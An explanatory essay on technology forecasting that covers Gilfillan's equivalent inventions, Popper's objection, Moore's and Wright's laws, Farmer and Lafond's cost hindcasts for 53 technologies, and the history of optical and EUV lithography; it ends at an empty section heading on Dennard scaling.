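# Steady trends and unpredictable breakthroughs in technology forecasting

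## Forecasting a trend and forecasting a breakthrough

Technology forecasting is the attempt to predict what machines, materials and processes will be available, when, and how well they will work. It has existed in some form for more than a century, but it became an organised discipline only after the Second World War, when the United States government wanted to identify the fields that would matter to its military. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) defines it broadly enough to include both the invention of a technology and its later performance.

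A trend forecast is a prediction of the level that a metric, meaning any quantity people track over time, will reach by a given date. An event forecast is a prediction that a particular thing will be invented, discovered or achieved by a given date. In 2006, for example, a forecaster could have tried to predict what it would cost in 2010 to buy the computing capacity for a million instructions per second (MIPS), which would be a trend forecast. Predicting which invention would bring the cost down that far, perhaps a finer way of printing circuits or a new chip design, would be an event forecast. The hardest events to forecast are breakthroughs, which are single advances whose content and date nobody could have predicted from earlier progress.

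Forecasters have usually predicted trends by extending a line through past figures, and events by asking experts. To forecast events, the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force, developed the Delphi method, in which experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, read a summary of everyone's answers, and may then revise their own. In one exercise, which RAND reported in 1964, participants listed the breakthroughs they thought both urgently needed and feasible within 50 years.

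A good trend can still help forecasters predict events, because it indicates when something will become cheap enough to build. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) reviewed a set of old forecasts and judged about 80% of those on computers and communications correct, compared with less than half in other fields. Albright attributed the higher accuracy to steady trends that were already visible in computing in 1967.

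### Gilfillan's equivalent inventions

The American sociologist S. Colum Gilfillan made an early case that forecasters could predict inventions without knowing how they would work. He made it in "The Prediction of Inventions", part of a 1937 US government study directed by his colleague William Ogburn. According to *Innovation Without the Word* (Godin, 2010), Gilfillan thought that small inventions add up to trends, which a forecaster can extend. He also wrote of "functionally equivalent inventions", different means by which different people reach the same goal. If a need is pressing and there are several ways to meet it, a forecaster can expect that somebody will meet it, even without knowing which way will succeed.

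Suppose that five teams try different methods of reaching the same goal, and each has a 40% chance of success. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one team succeeds is 1 − 0.6^5, or about 92%. A forecast that the goal will be reached is therefore fairly safe, even though a forecast that a particular method will succeed is more likely to be wrong than right. But if the outcomes are not independent, for example because all five methods depend on the same missing material, they may all fail together, and the chance of reaching the goal can be as low as 40%.

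In *Invention and the Patent System*, Gilfillan (1964) described cases in which different methods could serve the same purpose. James Watt wanted to use a crank in his steam engine but found that someone else had patented that use. He devised the sun-and-planet gear instead, and dropped it when the crank patent expired. A forecaster who had expected steam engines to turn wheels would have been right with either device. Gilfillan also mentioned the effort to make uranium explosive, in which researchers started on five methods and carried three through.

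In 1922 Ogburn and a co-author listed 148 inventions and discoveries as evidence that inventors often arrive at the same thing independently. Calculus is the usual example. Ogburn argued that if Newton had died young, Leibniz would have found it, and that without either man some other mathematician would have. But such a list necessarily omits needs that nobody managed to meet, and Ogburn himself pointed out that many long-standing needs still had no satisfactory solution.

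In his review of the field, *The Economics of Invention* (1959), the economist Richard Nelson raised a more damaging problem for anyone who has to name a date. He accepted that Gilfillan's view of invention as almost automatic might hold "as a broad statistical mean", but wrote that single inventions were "anything but mechanical, automatic, and predictable". If Charles Goodyear had not discovered how to vulcanise rubber in 1839, perhaps someone else would have, but critics could fairly ask how soon. Nelson also argued that Gilfillan put too much weight on demand, since many inventions came when they did because a recent scientific advance had made them easier, and major scientific advances often seem to arrive regardless of what society needs.

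Gilfillan's own book illustrates the problem with dates. In 1964 he thought that one of the neglected fundamental inventions was a newspaper that would arrive by radio and be printed at home. People did eventually get their news at home electronically, but only decades later and through the web.

Gilfillan and the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who corresponded in the 1930s, also disagreed about how progress looks from close up. Gilfillan believed that important inventions grow by small additions, as living things evolve. Schumpeter thought that economic change came in "jerks or jumps", as Ballandonne (2017) recounts in *On Geniuses and Heroes*. A smooth trend is expected on Gilfillan's view but needs further explanation on Schumpeter's, which implies that a metric close to the innovation should move in steps.

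### Kurzweil's gas molecules

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil (2006) said that the fate of a particular project is hard to predict, but that he could give a figure "likely to be correct" for the cost of a MIPS in 2010 or of sequencing a base pair of DNA in 2012. He said he had been making such forecasts for 20 years and that the trends had tracked very accurately.

Kurzweil used a comparison to thermodynamics to explain how overall technological progress can be predictable when individual projects are not. Nobody can predict the path of a single molecule in a gas, but physicists can predict the overall properties of the gas with great precision, even though it contains trillions of trillions of molecules colliding chaotically. In his account, technology likewise consists of a vast number of unpredictable projects that together produce a predictable outcome. The comparison holds for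 a given metric only if the projects behind it are numerous and independent enough, which has to be checked separately.

Kurzweil (2005), in *Kurzweil's Law*, applied the same idea to the dispute then under way over stem cell research. He predicted that strict American rules would not slow breakthroughs, because scientists could work in other countries or find other techniques. This is close to Gilfillan's argument about equivalent inventions, but Gilfillan wanted to know whether a particular need would be met, while Kurzweil was mainly interested in the level of a metric.

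### Popper's argument against predicting discoveries

The philosopher Karl Popper gave the best-known argument that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge. In *The Poverty of Historicism*, he argued against the belief, which he found in Marxism among other places, that a science of history could foretell the future of society. The growth of knowledge strongly influences human history, he reasoned, and no rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow. Therefore no such method can predict the future course of history, and no theory of history can work the way theoretical physics does.

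Popper's argument depends mostly on his claim that the growth of scientific knowledge cannot be predicted. He reasoned that people cannot know today what they will first discover tomorrow. Anyone who had described the transistor in 1940 in enough detail for an engineer to build one would have invented it.

Popper's argument is convincing, but it rules out only forecasts that require the undiscovered knowledge itself, such as those about the content of a discovery. Someone who knows that chip makers have cut the cost of a transistor in each of the past 30 years can estimate the odds and size of another cut next year without knowing how engineers will achieve it. Forecasters can also predict some events, provided they specify what a technology will do and not how it will do it. For example, a prediction in 1964 that people would have a typewriter that takes dictation by the end of the century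 did not require knowing how such a machine would work.

Popper had another objection, which does apply to trend forecasts. He held that a trend is a fact about one stretch of history, not a law of nature. It lasts only as long as the conditions behind it, and a trend that has run for centuries may change within a decade. The National Research Council similarly advises forecasters to consider what drove a trend in the past, because extrapolation becomes less useful when those drivers change substantially.

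### The mathematics of a trend

Growth by a constant percentage is hard to read on an ordinary chart, so forecasters mostly use a logarithmic scale, on which equal distances stand for equal ratios. The distance from $1,000 to $100 is the same as from $10 to $1. Kurzweil counted 24 doublings since he came to MIT in the computing power that a given sum buys, a factor of nearly 17 million. On an ordinary chart one metre tall, the line would have risen only a quarter of a millimetre by the twelfth doubling. On a logarithmic chart of the same height, each doubling takes up about four centimetres, and steady percentage growth appears as a straight line. The logarithmic scale can also make a forecast look more accurate than it is, because an error by a factor of two takes up only about four centimetres.

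Moore's law began as an observation about the number of components on a computer chip. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, work with a general form that applies to other technologies too. It is the claim that a technology's cost falls by a roughly constant percentage each year:

p = p0·e^(μt)

Here p0 is the starting cost, t is the number of years elapsed, and μ is the drift, the average yearly change in the logarithm of the cost. The drift is negative when the cost is falling. If a product costs $100 today and has a drift of −0.1, it will cost 100·e^(−1), or about $37, in ten years, a fall of 9.5% a year. The drift differs from one technology to another, and Farmer and Lafond also allow for random movement around it, so their forecast is a range of likely costs.

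Computing has had a very steep drift. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) estimates that computing power per dollar grew about tenfold every four years for a quarter of a century, which is a drift of −0.58, or a 44% fall in cost each year. It also finds slower progress in the last years of its data, so even for computing the drift was only roughly constant.

Wright's law, or the experience curve, puts cumulative production in the place of the calendar. It takes its name from the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright, who described the pattern in aircraft manufacture in 1936, and it is the claim that cost falls by a constant percentage with each doubling of everything produced so far:

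cost = a·x^(−b)

In this formula, x is cumulative production, a is the cost of the first unit, and b sets how steeply the cost falls. Doubling x multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), so the learning rate, the percentage fall in cost per doubling, is 1 − 2^(−b). With b = 0.322, the learning rate is 20%, so if the first unit costs $1,000, the second costs $800, the fourth $640, and the 1,024th, after ten doublings, about $107.

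Most of that saving comes early, because each doubling takes twice as many new units as the one before. Nelson describes a similar pattern in manufacturing studies by the economists Werner Hirsch and Harold Asher, who found that a new product's unit cost dropped rapidly at first and then more slowly. Hirsch believed that much of the reduction came from changes to the product and process that experience had made possible.

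When cumulative production doubles at regular intervals, Moore's law and Wright's law give the same forecast. With a 20% learning rate and a doubling every three years, for example, the cost falls by about 7% a year under both. The forecasts differ when production speeds up or slows down. If every factory closed tomorrow, the cost would still fall next year according to Moore's law, but would stay the same according to Wright's law.

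Neither formula has a floor, yet individual techniques do run into limits. In Gilfillan's account, improvements to a basic invention come faster as people gain practical experience with it, then tail off as they approach what is physically possible. On a chart against time, the performance of such a technique forms an S-curve, with a slow start, a steep middle and a flat top. A common formula for it is the logistic curve. Here is one with a ceiling of 100:

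performance = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.5(t − 10)))

This technique's score never passes 100, but its early growth looks exponential. It scores 1.8, 4.7 and 11.9 in years 2, 4 and 6, multiplying by at least two and a half every two years. A forecaster who knew only those figures could easily assume that this growth would continue and expect a score of more than 180 by year 12. The actual score that year is 73.

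A metric can keep improving after one technique levels off if another replaces it, as when transistors replaced vacuum tubes in computing. A trend forecast that extends past the current technique's limit therefore includes an event forecast, namely that someone will have a successor ready in time.

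## How well past trends predicted the costs of 53 technologies

Anyone who extends a trend also needs to know how far the future is likely to stray from it, which Farmer and Lafond tried to measure. They picked a date in the past, forecast a technology's later costs using only the figures available by then, and compared these forecasts, called hindcasts, with the actual costs.

Technology costs have changed in such different ways that a sceptic has good reason to ask for a test like this. After inflation, the price of coal has fluctuated by a factor of about three over 150 years, with no lasting trend. American nuclear electricity and solar modules both date from the 1950s, but nuclear electricity became two or three times more expensive, while solar modules became more than 2,000 times cheaper.

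### A random walk with drift

Farmer and Lafond add chance to Moore's law by describing a technology's cost like this:

y_t = y_(t−1) + μ + n_t

Here y_t is the logarithm of the cost in year t, μ is the drift, and n_t is a random shock, which in the simplest version is independent of the shocks in other years. The standard deviation of the shocks, K, is the technology's volatility. Statisticians call this model a random walk with drift.

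The more traditional method is a regression on time, which fits a straight line to the logarithm of the cost and treats each year's departure from the line as temporary. Suppose a product costs $100 and a forecaster expects it to get 10% cheaper every year. Next year it should cost $90, but a material shortage pushes it to $108. A forecaster using the regression still expects $81 the year after, while one using a random walk starts from $108 and expects about $97. In a random walk, each shock stays in the cost unless later shocks cancel it, so shocks accumulate and distant years are much harder to forecast than near ones. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially over short horizons.

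Two things can make such a forecast wrong. The first is future shocks. Each adds K² to the variance of the error, and the variances of independent shocks add up, so after τ years they come to τK². The second is a misjudged slope. The forecaster estimates the drift by averaging the last m yearly changes, and the variance of that average is K²/m. A mistake in the yearly drift is repeated every year, so after τ years it is τ times as large and its variance τ² times as large, or τ²K²/m. Adding the two and dividing by K² gives the growth of the squared error:

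A = τ + τ²/m

The typical error in the logarithm of the cost is then K√A. If the slope is estimated from five yearly changes, a forecast five years ahead has A = 5 + 5, half from shocks and half from error in the slope. A forecast twenty years ahead has A = 20 + 80, so error in the slope accounts for four fifths of A. A longer record reduces only the slope term. The average of the yearly changes depends only on the first and last costs in the window, so an unusual cost at either end changes the slope of the whole forecast.

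### The hindcasts

Most of the data came from a collection of cost records at the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre in New Mexico, and technologies were included mainly because somebody had published figures for them. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. They class 39 of these as chemicals. The rest include transistors, wind turbines, Japanese beer and American milk.

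For each technology, Farmer and Lafond estimated the drift and volatility from five yearly changes, forecast the years that followed, then moved the window forward a year and repeated the process. This produced 6,391 hindcasts up to 20 years ahead. They amount to far fewer separate tests, because the windows overlap and a long record yields many more hindcasts than a short one. Milk, with 79 years of data, accounts for about a fifth of the hindcasts, while DNA sequencing, with 13 years, accounts for only 28. To account for the overlaps, Farmer and Lafond simulated many artificial datasets of the same shape and compared the forecast errors with those from the real data. They also found that giving each technology equal weight did not change the overall pattern.

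The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as independent shocks would produce. Farmer and Lafond therefore allowed part of each shock to carry over into the next year:

n_t = v_t + θv_(t−1)

In this version, v_t is the new shock and θ is the share of last year's shock that carries over into this year. When θ is positive, the changes are positively autocorrelated, so unusually good years tend to cluster, as do bad ones. Surprises then reinforce each other, which widens the forecast errors. Setting θ = 0.63 matched the observed errors well at almost every horizon.

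Farmer and Lafond chose that value because it matched the errors, so the agreement is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been. When they estimated θ separately from each technology's cost record, the average was only about 0.25, too low to explain the errors. They think θ probably differs between technologies, but most of the records are too short to show it. The higher value they chose may partly make up for other things the model leaves out. Still, a single value fit the errors at 20 different horizons when it could easily have failed to fit them all.

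The hindcasts showed no significant bias towards optimism or pessimism up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast, although few technologies had long enough records to test this.

The best evidence that trends last is that when Farmer and Lafond fitted them to more data, using up to 16 yearly changes, the forecast errors shrank by roughly as much as they would if each technology's drift were constant. If drifts changed often, the older data would have made the forecasts less accurate. Some of the records contain clear structural breaks, which are lasting changes in a trend's slope or level, but these were not large or common enough to ruin the forecasts as a whole.

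The hindcasts support the model's error ranges, which can be very wide. For a technology with a volatility of 0.15, a forecast 20 years ahead based on five yearly changes is typically off by a factor of 4.5, even if the shocks are independent.

### Solar modules, transistors and DNA sequencing

A forecaster with a longer record of costs can make more accurate forecasts. This table shows the error factors for forecasts five years ahead, based on Farmer and Lafond's estimates and all the yearly changes in each record. An error factor of 1.4 means that, about two thirds of the time, the cost should fall between the forecast divided by 1.4 and the forecast multiplied by 1.4.

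| Technology | Drift | Volatility | Yearly changes | Forecast, as a share of today's cost | Error factor, θ = 0 | Error factor, θ = 0.63 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar modules | −0.10 | 0.15 | 33 | 61% | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Transistors | −0.50 | 0.24 | 37 | 8% | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| DNA sequencing | −0.84 | 0.83 | 12 | 1.5% | 9 | 18 |

For solar modules with θ = 0, A is 5 + 25/33, or about 5.8. Its square root is 2.4. Multiplying that by the volatility gives 0.36, and e^0.36 is about 1.4. A module that costs $100 today should cost about $61 in five years, with a range from $42 to $87. The same calculation for $100 worth of DNA sequencing gives $1.50, with a range from about 16 cents to $14.

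The forecast for DNA sequencing is much less precise than the one for solar modules, but a large fall in cost is more certain. At the top of the forecast range, sequencing would still be 86% cheaper than today, while solar modules would be only 13% cheaper. The sequencing forecast is precise enough to help someone decide whether to plan for cheap sequencing, but not to write next decade's budget.

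Across the 53 technologies, those that improved faster were also more volatile. Farmer and Lafond fitted a straight line, volatility = 0.02 − 0.76 × drift, which accounted for 87% of the variation in volatility. They had no prior reason to expect this relationship. They say it could be because investors in technology face a trade-off between risk and return, or because rapid improvement amplifies fluctuations.

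The pattern is less secure than the 87% suggests, because the straight line depends heavily on the only five technologies with a drift steeper than −0.12 (transistors, memory chips, hard disks, laser diodes and DNA sequencing). A fit on logarithmic scales, which gives the slower technologies more influence, accounted for 73%. Requiring clear improvement also excluded products that were both slow and volatile. American corn, for example, had a drift of −0.02 and a volatility of 0.17, while the line predicts a volatility of about 0.04 at that drift.

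### Moore's law against Wright's law

Like Moore's law, the random walk uses only time, not production, to forecast costs. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested whether production figures improve forecasts in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, running hindcasts for 62 technologies with six formulas. Besides Moore's and Wright's laws, these included one based on annual production, to represent economies of scale, and one that combined time with cumulative production. The combined formula fitted past data well but forecast so erratically that they left it out of the final comparison. This is a common result of overfitting, in which a formula with more adjustable numbers fits accidents in the data as if they were part of a pattern.

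Of the formulas tested, Wright's law gave the best forecasts, and Moore's law was close behind. For the typical technology, forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5 after ten years and nearly 3 after 20. Forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas.

Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, repeated the comparison with random-walk versions of the two laws. They used 51 of the 53 technologies, leaving out DNA sequencing because they had no production figures for it. When one law made a large error, the other usually made a similar one in the same direction. Wright's law did slightly better, but the researchers based its forecasts on actual future production, which a real forecaster wouldn't know.

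The forecasts were so similar because cumulative production grew at a fairly steady rate for most of these products. Adding up past production smooths out yearly swings. For aluminium, the standard deviation of the yearly growth rate was 0.26 for production but only 0.04 for cumulative production. When cumulative production grows this steadily, predicting costs from it is almost the same as predicting them from time. For solar modules, Moore's law implied a drift of −0.1213, and Wright's law, assuming steady growth in production, implied −0.1209.

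This agreement makes it hard to tell from past data whether production itself makes things cheaper. A government that subsidises a technology to lower its cost is relying on Wright's law being causal, which Lafond and colleagues stress nobody has established. Falling costs may also explain some of the growth in production, because cheaper products sell better. For a forecaster who only wants the cost in a given year and expects production to keep growing as before, Moore's law is simpler and almost as accurate.

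Wright's law also requires a forecast of production, which can be wrong. In an Oxford thesis on S-curves, Wagenvoort (2026) found that the standard ways of fitting them tend to underestimate the level at which adoption will stop growing. A forecaster who underestimates adoption will also overestimate future costs. Even with a correct production forecast, the forecaster must decide whose production to count. *The structure of technological learning*, a study of the electrolysers that make hydrogen from water, shows that assumptions about whether experience spreads between regions and designs can change a forecast substantially, even when the learning rate is the same.

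### The technologies left out

The 13 technologies that Farmer and Lafond removed include crude oil, petrol, refined sugar, gas pipelines and nuclear electricity. Nuclear electricity had a drift of +0.13, so its cost rose by about 14% a year. Farmer and Lafond used each technology's full record, including the years the hindcasts were meant to predict, to judge whether it had improved, so a forecaster at the time could not have known which technologies they would remove.

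This matters most for technologies whose progress stopped. Suppose a product's cost falls for ten years and then returns to its original level over the next ten. A forecaster in year ten would have predicted further falls and been badly wrong. But the product shows no improvement over the full 20 years, so the selection rule would have removed it. The rule therefore tends to exclude cases in which progress fell short of the forecast, and even without those cases the long-range hindcasts were somewhat too optimistic.

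It is less clear that nuclear power would have hurt the results. The model allows costs to rise, so a forecaster using it after several years of increases would have predicted more. Farmer and Lafond note that for several decades expert forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by roughly a factor of three.

Farmer and Lafond defend their selection by saying that they wanted to study technologies that are improving, and that their basic results do not depend on which data they include. To check this, they removed about half of the 53 technologies at random, 10,000 times, and the forecast errors grew with the horizon in the same way. This is good evidence that a few unusual technologies do not drive the result. However, they never added back the 13 technologies they had excluded, so the check cannot show how leaving those out affected the results.

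The earlier study by Nagy and colleagues provides a partial answer, because it included technologies whether or not they had improved. Refined cane sugar, which Farmer and Lafond later removed, was among the products with the most accurate forecasts. A cost that barely changes is easy to predict, so leaving out such products may even have made forecasting look harder than it is.

But both studies used cost data that other researchers had chosen to collect, often to show an experience curve. Lafond and colleagues accept that their sample, from the same source, probably has a "strong sample bias". *Metric selection bias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar complaint about using Moore's law to measure scientific progress in general. People choose it because it is a famous success, so it is not representative of all the things that might have improved.

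A later study by Meng, Way and colleagues, *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (2021), avoided selecting technologies by their success. It covered six energy technologies that had both observed costs and expert forecasts. The review *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024) lists them as nuclear electricity, onshore wind, offshore wind, solar modules and two kinds of electrolyser. Meng, Way and colleagues used versions of Moore's and Wright's laws to make forecasts from various past years, then compared both these and the experts' forecasts with actual costs in 2019.

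Overall, the models' central forecasts were closer to the observed costs than the experts' were, and their ranges contained those costs much more often. Yet every method underestimated progress in almost all the technologies, the opposite of the error that Farmer and Lafond found at long horizons. Meng and colleagues think the likely cause was a shift across the whole energy sector, driven by policy and by social and market forces. If so, the six results are not independent, since the same policies could have made several technologies cheaper at once. The test covers too few technologies to settle the selection problem, but it shows that trend forecasts can also be too pessimistic.

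### The record of expert forecasts

*A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021) reports that reviews of past cost and performance forecasts have repeatedly found that experts often give ranges that are too narrow. Wind energy costs also fell much further between 2015 and 2020 than specialists had predicted in a 2015 survey. In a similar survey in 2020, specialists expected costs in 2050 to be half of what the earlier survey had predicted, according to *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs*.

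A new technology may have no cost record to extrapolate, so forecasters still need experts. One option is to ask them about things they can judge more reliably. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a 2024 method in which experts rate a design's complexity and how much each installation needs customising. The researchers then match the ratings to the learning rates of similar existing technologies. When they checked the method against past costs of wind power and two kinds of solar power, the projected ranges overlapped with the actual costs by 83% to 100%.

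Experts' predictions of inventions are harder to score and have a poor record. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared Americans' predictions from those years with what happened and found that fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. General technical expertise helped slightly at best, and expertise in the particular field did not help.

The best-known list is from *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank. It names 100 innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright reviewed this list. Muehlhauser (2016) explains in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* that eight experts scored each item from 1 to 5, and an item counted as accurate if its average was 2 or lower. About 45% of the items passed. Widespread business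 use of computers and direct satellite broadcasts to homes were among the best, and human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives were among the worst.

Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates behind the list. Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected about that share of the innovations to arrive in time, which would make them hugely overconfident. He notes that the book is ambiguous about how much it was meant to predict, and that many items are too vague to score reliably. Nobody asked other experts in 1967 to rate the same list, so there is no baseline for the 45% figure.

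Accuracy scores also depend on who grades the forecasts. The futurist Andy Hines rated his own and his colleagues' forecasts about 67% accurate, and Kurzweil claimed that 78% of his had been exactly right. Albright's outside panel produced a much lower figure, which Hines found sobering to reread.

Albright credited steady trends for the good forecasts in computing, but a belief in trends may also explain some of the failures elsewhere. Kay (1998), in *The future is not what it used to be*, argues that anyone in 1966 who projected the historical pace of change in materials, transport and medicines would have expected far more change than happened, and would have expected too little only in electronics. Luu, in *Futurist predictions*, found that people who applied one big idea to every question, such as the supreme importance of Moore's law, generally forecast poorly even when the idea was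 right. A cost trend measured over decades is a much better guide than a general impression that a field is moving fast.

The 45% for Kahn and Wiener's list and the error factors for the 53 technologies measure different things. Kahn and Wiener had to predict whether something would exist, whereas every product in Farmer and Lafond's data was already being made and had been through several years of cost changes before the first hindcast began. A database of costs could not include a failed prediction from 1967 such as human hibernation, because nobody has ever sold it.

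## Computer hardware

Transistors had one of the steepest drifts among the 53 technologies, at −0.50, so their cost fell by about 39% a year. Many people call this trend Moore's law, but they also use the name for growth in the number of transistors on a chip and in the speed of computers. For about 30 years all three improved together, so the choice of metric hardly mattered to forecasters. In the mid-2000s clock speeds nearly stopped rising while transistor counts kept growing, so whether a forecast came true began to depend on the metric it used.

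### Moore's two forecasts

In 1965 Gordon Moore was head of research and development at Fairchild Semiconductor, an early maker of integrated circuits (silicon chips that each hold many electronic components). According to the Computer History Museum, he drew a line through five points for the years 1959 to 1964 and extended it to 1975. Each point showed the number of components per chip that gave the lowest cost per component. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) wrote that this number had roughly doubled every year. He expected it to keep doing so for at least ten years and to reach 65,000 in 1975.

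The cost per component is lowest at a certain number of components per chip. Adding components spreads the cost of the silicon and packaging over more of them, but it also makes it more likely that a flaw will ruin the chip. In 1965, Moore put the lowest-cost number at 50 and expected it to reach about 1,000 by 1970, when a component would cost a tenth as much to make. That is a fall of 37% a year, close to the rate that Farmer and Lafond later found in a much longer record.

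Ten years later, Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, reported that the number of components had indeed doubled about every year. At that rate it had grown about 65,000-fold since 1959, and he split this growth into three factors:

| Source of growth | Contribution, 1959–1975 | Moore's expectation in 1975 |
|---|---|---|
| Larger chips | about 20-fold | No change in the trend |
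| Finer lines and spacing | about 32-fold | No change in the trend |
| Cleverer circuits and devices | about 100-fold | At most another factor of four |

Cleverness had meant using the chip's area for components instead of for wiring and the gaps between components. The densest memory chips of 1975 had almost no wasted space left, so Moore concluded that growth had to slow. He suggested that by the end of the decade the number of components might be doubling every two years. The table roughly supports that figure. Its first two factors multiply to 640, or 9.3 doublings in 16 years, which is one every 1.7 years.

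Moore had predicted a structural break, and he got its size about right. *50 Billion Transistors in 50 Years* (Jani, 2021) traces the growth of microprocessors from 2,300 transistors on the Intel 4004 to 54 billion five decades later. That is 24.5 doublings, or one every two years. If the count had kept doubling every year, it would have been almost 50 million times higher. The comparison is rough because the later chip is a graphics processor and much larger than the 4004, but choosing different chips could not close a gap of that size.

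Both forecasts extended lines on a logarithmic chart. The 1975 forecast did better over the long run because Moore had worked out what was causing the trend and noticed that one of the causes was about to run out. He needed to know that circuit lines could still get much finer, but not which inventions would make them so.

### The long life of optical lithography

Most of that room lay in photolithography, the process that prints circuits on silicon. Chip makers coat a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive chemical called a resist and shine light onto it through a patterned template called a mask. They wash away the exposed resist and use what remains as a stencil for the next layer of material. Henderson (1994), in *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, reports that they might repeat this up to 20 times for one chip, aligning each layer precisely with the one below.

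The finest detail that such a machine can print follows from a formula known as the Rayleigh criterion:

resolution = k × wavelength / numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures the size of the lens, and k depends on the resist and the optics. A smaller resolution is better. In 1977 experts took k to be about 1 and the largest practical aperture to be about 0.167. The light then in use had a wavelength of 436 nanometres (billionths of a metre), which gave a resolution of 2.6 microns (millionths of a metre). The experts doubted that wavelengths below about 240 nanometres would be practical, so they put the limit of optical lithography at about 1.4 microns.

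They had a reason for ruling out bigger lenses. A lens keeps the image sharp only within a certain distance above and below the wafer, and this depth of focus shrinks with the square of the aperture:

depth of focus = 0.5 × wavelength / (numerical aperture)²

Chip makers wanted a depth of focus at least three times the resolution. Combining the formulas for resolution and depth of focus, with k = 1, gives a maximum aperture of 0.5/3, or 0.167. Both the 3 and the 1 described what chip makers could do at the time, although the resulting limit looked like a physical one.

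During the 1980s, lens makers produced apertures that experts had thought impossible, chip makers learned to work with a shallower depth of focus, and better resists brought k down to 0.8 in production. With an aperture of 0.43 and a k of 0.8, even the old 436-nanometre light gives a resolution of about 0.8 microns. By the time Henderson wrote, experts had moved the limit to about 0.2 microns and expected optical lithography to be replaced within three or four years, but these predictions were also wrong.

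Immersion lithography was one of the inventions that kept it going. In air, the numerical aperture cannot exceed 1. Engineers therefore put a layer of water between the lens and the wafer, which lets light arrive at steeper angles and raises the aperture as high as 1.35. With a wavelength of 193 nanometres and a k of 0.27, the resolution is about 39 nanometres, less than a thirtieth of the limit predicted in 1977. Engineers could print even finer patterns with a technique called multiple patterning, in which they split a dense pattern between several masks and print each set of lines in the gaps left by the others.

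Hardly anyone had planned on immersion lithography. According to Nanowerk (2014), the industry thought in the late 1990s that 193-nanometre light was inadequate for details much below 100 nanometres. It hoped that machines using 157-nanometre light would serve until something better arrived, but immersion lithography made them unnecessary.

The methods that experts expected to replace optical lithography had much better resolution from the start. Pease, who reviewed these methods, notes that researchers drew lines less than 100 nanometres wide with an electron beam in 1960. Several companies spent many millions of dollars on electron beams and X-rays in the 1970s and 1980s, and IBM alone spent more than a billion on X-rays. But these machines were notably slower than optical ones. A forecaster who knew about the electron beam in 1960 would have been right that chip makers would one day need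 such fine lines, but wrong about how they would print them. This illustrates Gilfillan's point about equivalent inventions.

### Extreme-ultraviolet lithography

Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which eventually did take over the finest layers, uses light with a wavelength of only 13.5 nanometres. The Dutch company ASML, the only firm that sells such machines for chip production, explains how they make the light:

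1. A generator shoots tiny drops of molten tin into a chamber at 70 metres per second.
2. A weak laser pulse flattens each drop into a pancake.
3. A stronger pulse vaporises the pancake and turns it into a plasma, a hot gas of charged particles, which gives off EUV light.
4. The machine repeats this 50,000 times a second.

Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the process has to take place in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. Each mirror absorbs about 30% of the light that reaches it. After 11 reflections, including one off the mask, only about 2% of the light (0.7^11) is left to print the circuit. With so little light, each wafer takes longer to expose, and a machine that prints too few wafers an hour is too expensive to use.

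Japanese researchers produced the first EUV images in the mid-1980s, and companies then repeatedly forecast when the technology would reach the factory. Intel (2001) expected manufacturing tools by 2005, and Intel (2004) aimed for high-volume production in 2009. In 2009 the company said production might start in 2013 (The Register, 2013), and by March 2011 it hoped to use EUV for a generation of chips due in the second half of 2015 (Fudzilla, 2011). The Taiwanese chip maker TSMC began the first commercial volume production in the second quarter of 2019 (TSMC, 2019).

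| Year of Intel's forecast | Expected year | Years ahead at the time | Years too early |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 2005 | 4 | 14 |
| 2004 | 2009 | 5 | 10 |
| 2009 | 2013 | 4 | 6 |
| 2011 | 2015 | 4 | 4 |

Between 2001 and 2011, the expected arrival date of EUV lithography moved back by ten years, so it was always four or five years away. Anyone who extrapolated these delays would have wrongly concluded that it would never arrive. The lithography expert Chris Mack made a similar mistake when he bet his Lotus that people would talk about EUV for two more years and then never again, as IEEE Spectrum's *Top 10 Facts Gleaned at EUV Litho Workshop* describes.

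EUV lithography arrived later than forecast partly because its developers misjudged which component would be hardest. According to *Making EUV* (Hofman, 2022), a history published by ASML, they expected the most trouble from the optics, but the German firm Zeiss dealt with that fairly quickly, and the light source became the main obstacle. ASML needed 250 watts of EUV light to print 125 wafers an hour. Laser Focus World's *EUV lithography revisited* reports that ASML's supplier Cymer had a rather unstable 30-watt source in 2007 and first showed how to reach 250 watts in 2014. Chip makers then needed several more years to learn to use the machines. Jos Benschop, who started ASML's EUV programme, has admitted that he once forecast volume production for 2006, which was 13 years too early.

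The delay affected the trend in transistor density much less than it affected the forecasts of EUV. Intel had once expected to need EUV for its 32-nanometre generation of chips, but TSMC sold 7-nanometre chips made without it for more than a year before introducing its first EUV process. (These figures are names for successive generations and no longer measure any part of the transistor.) The substitutes for EUV cost more, however. Works in Progress' *The world's most complex machine* explains that one EUV exposure can replace three or four rounds of patterning, and that chips of the 5-nanometre generation might have needed as many as 100 steps without it. The delay therefore probably slowed the fall in the cost of a transistor more than it slowed the growth in the number of transistors.

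### The end of Dennard scaling

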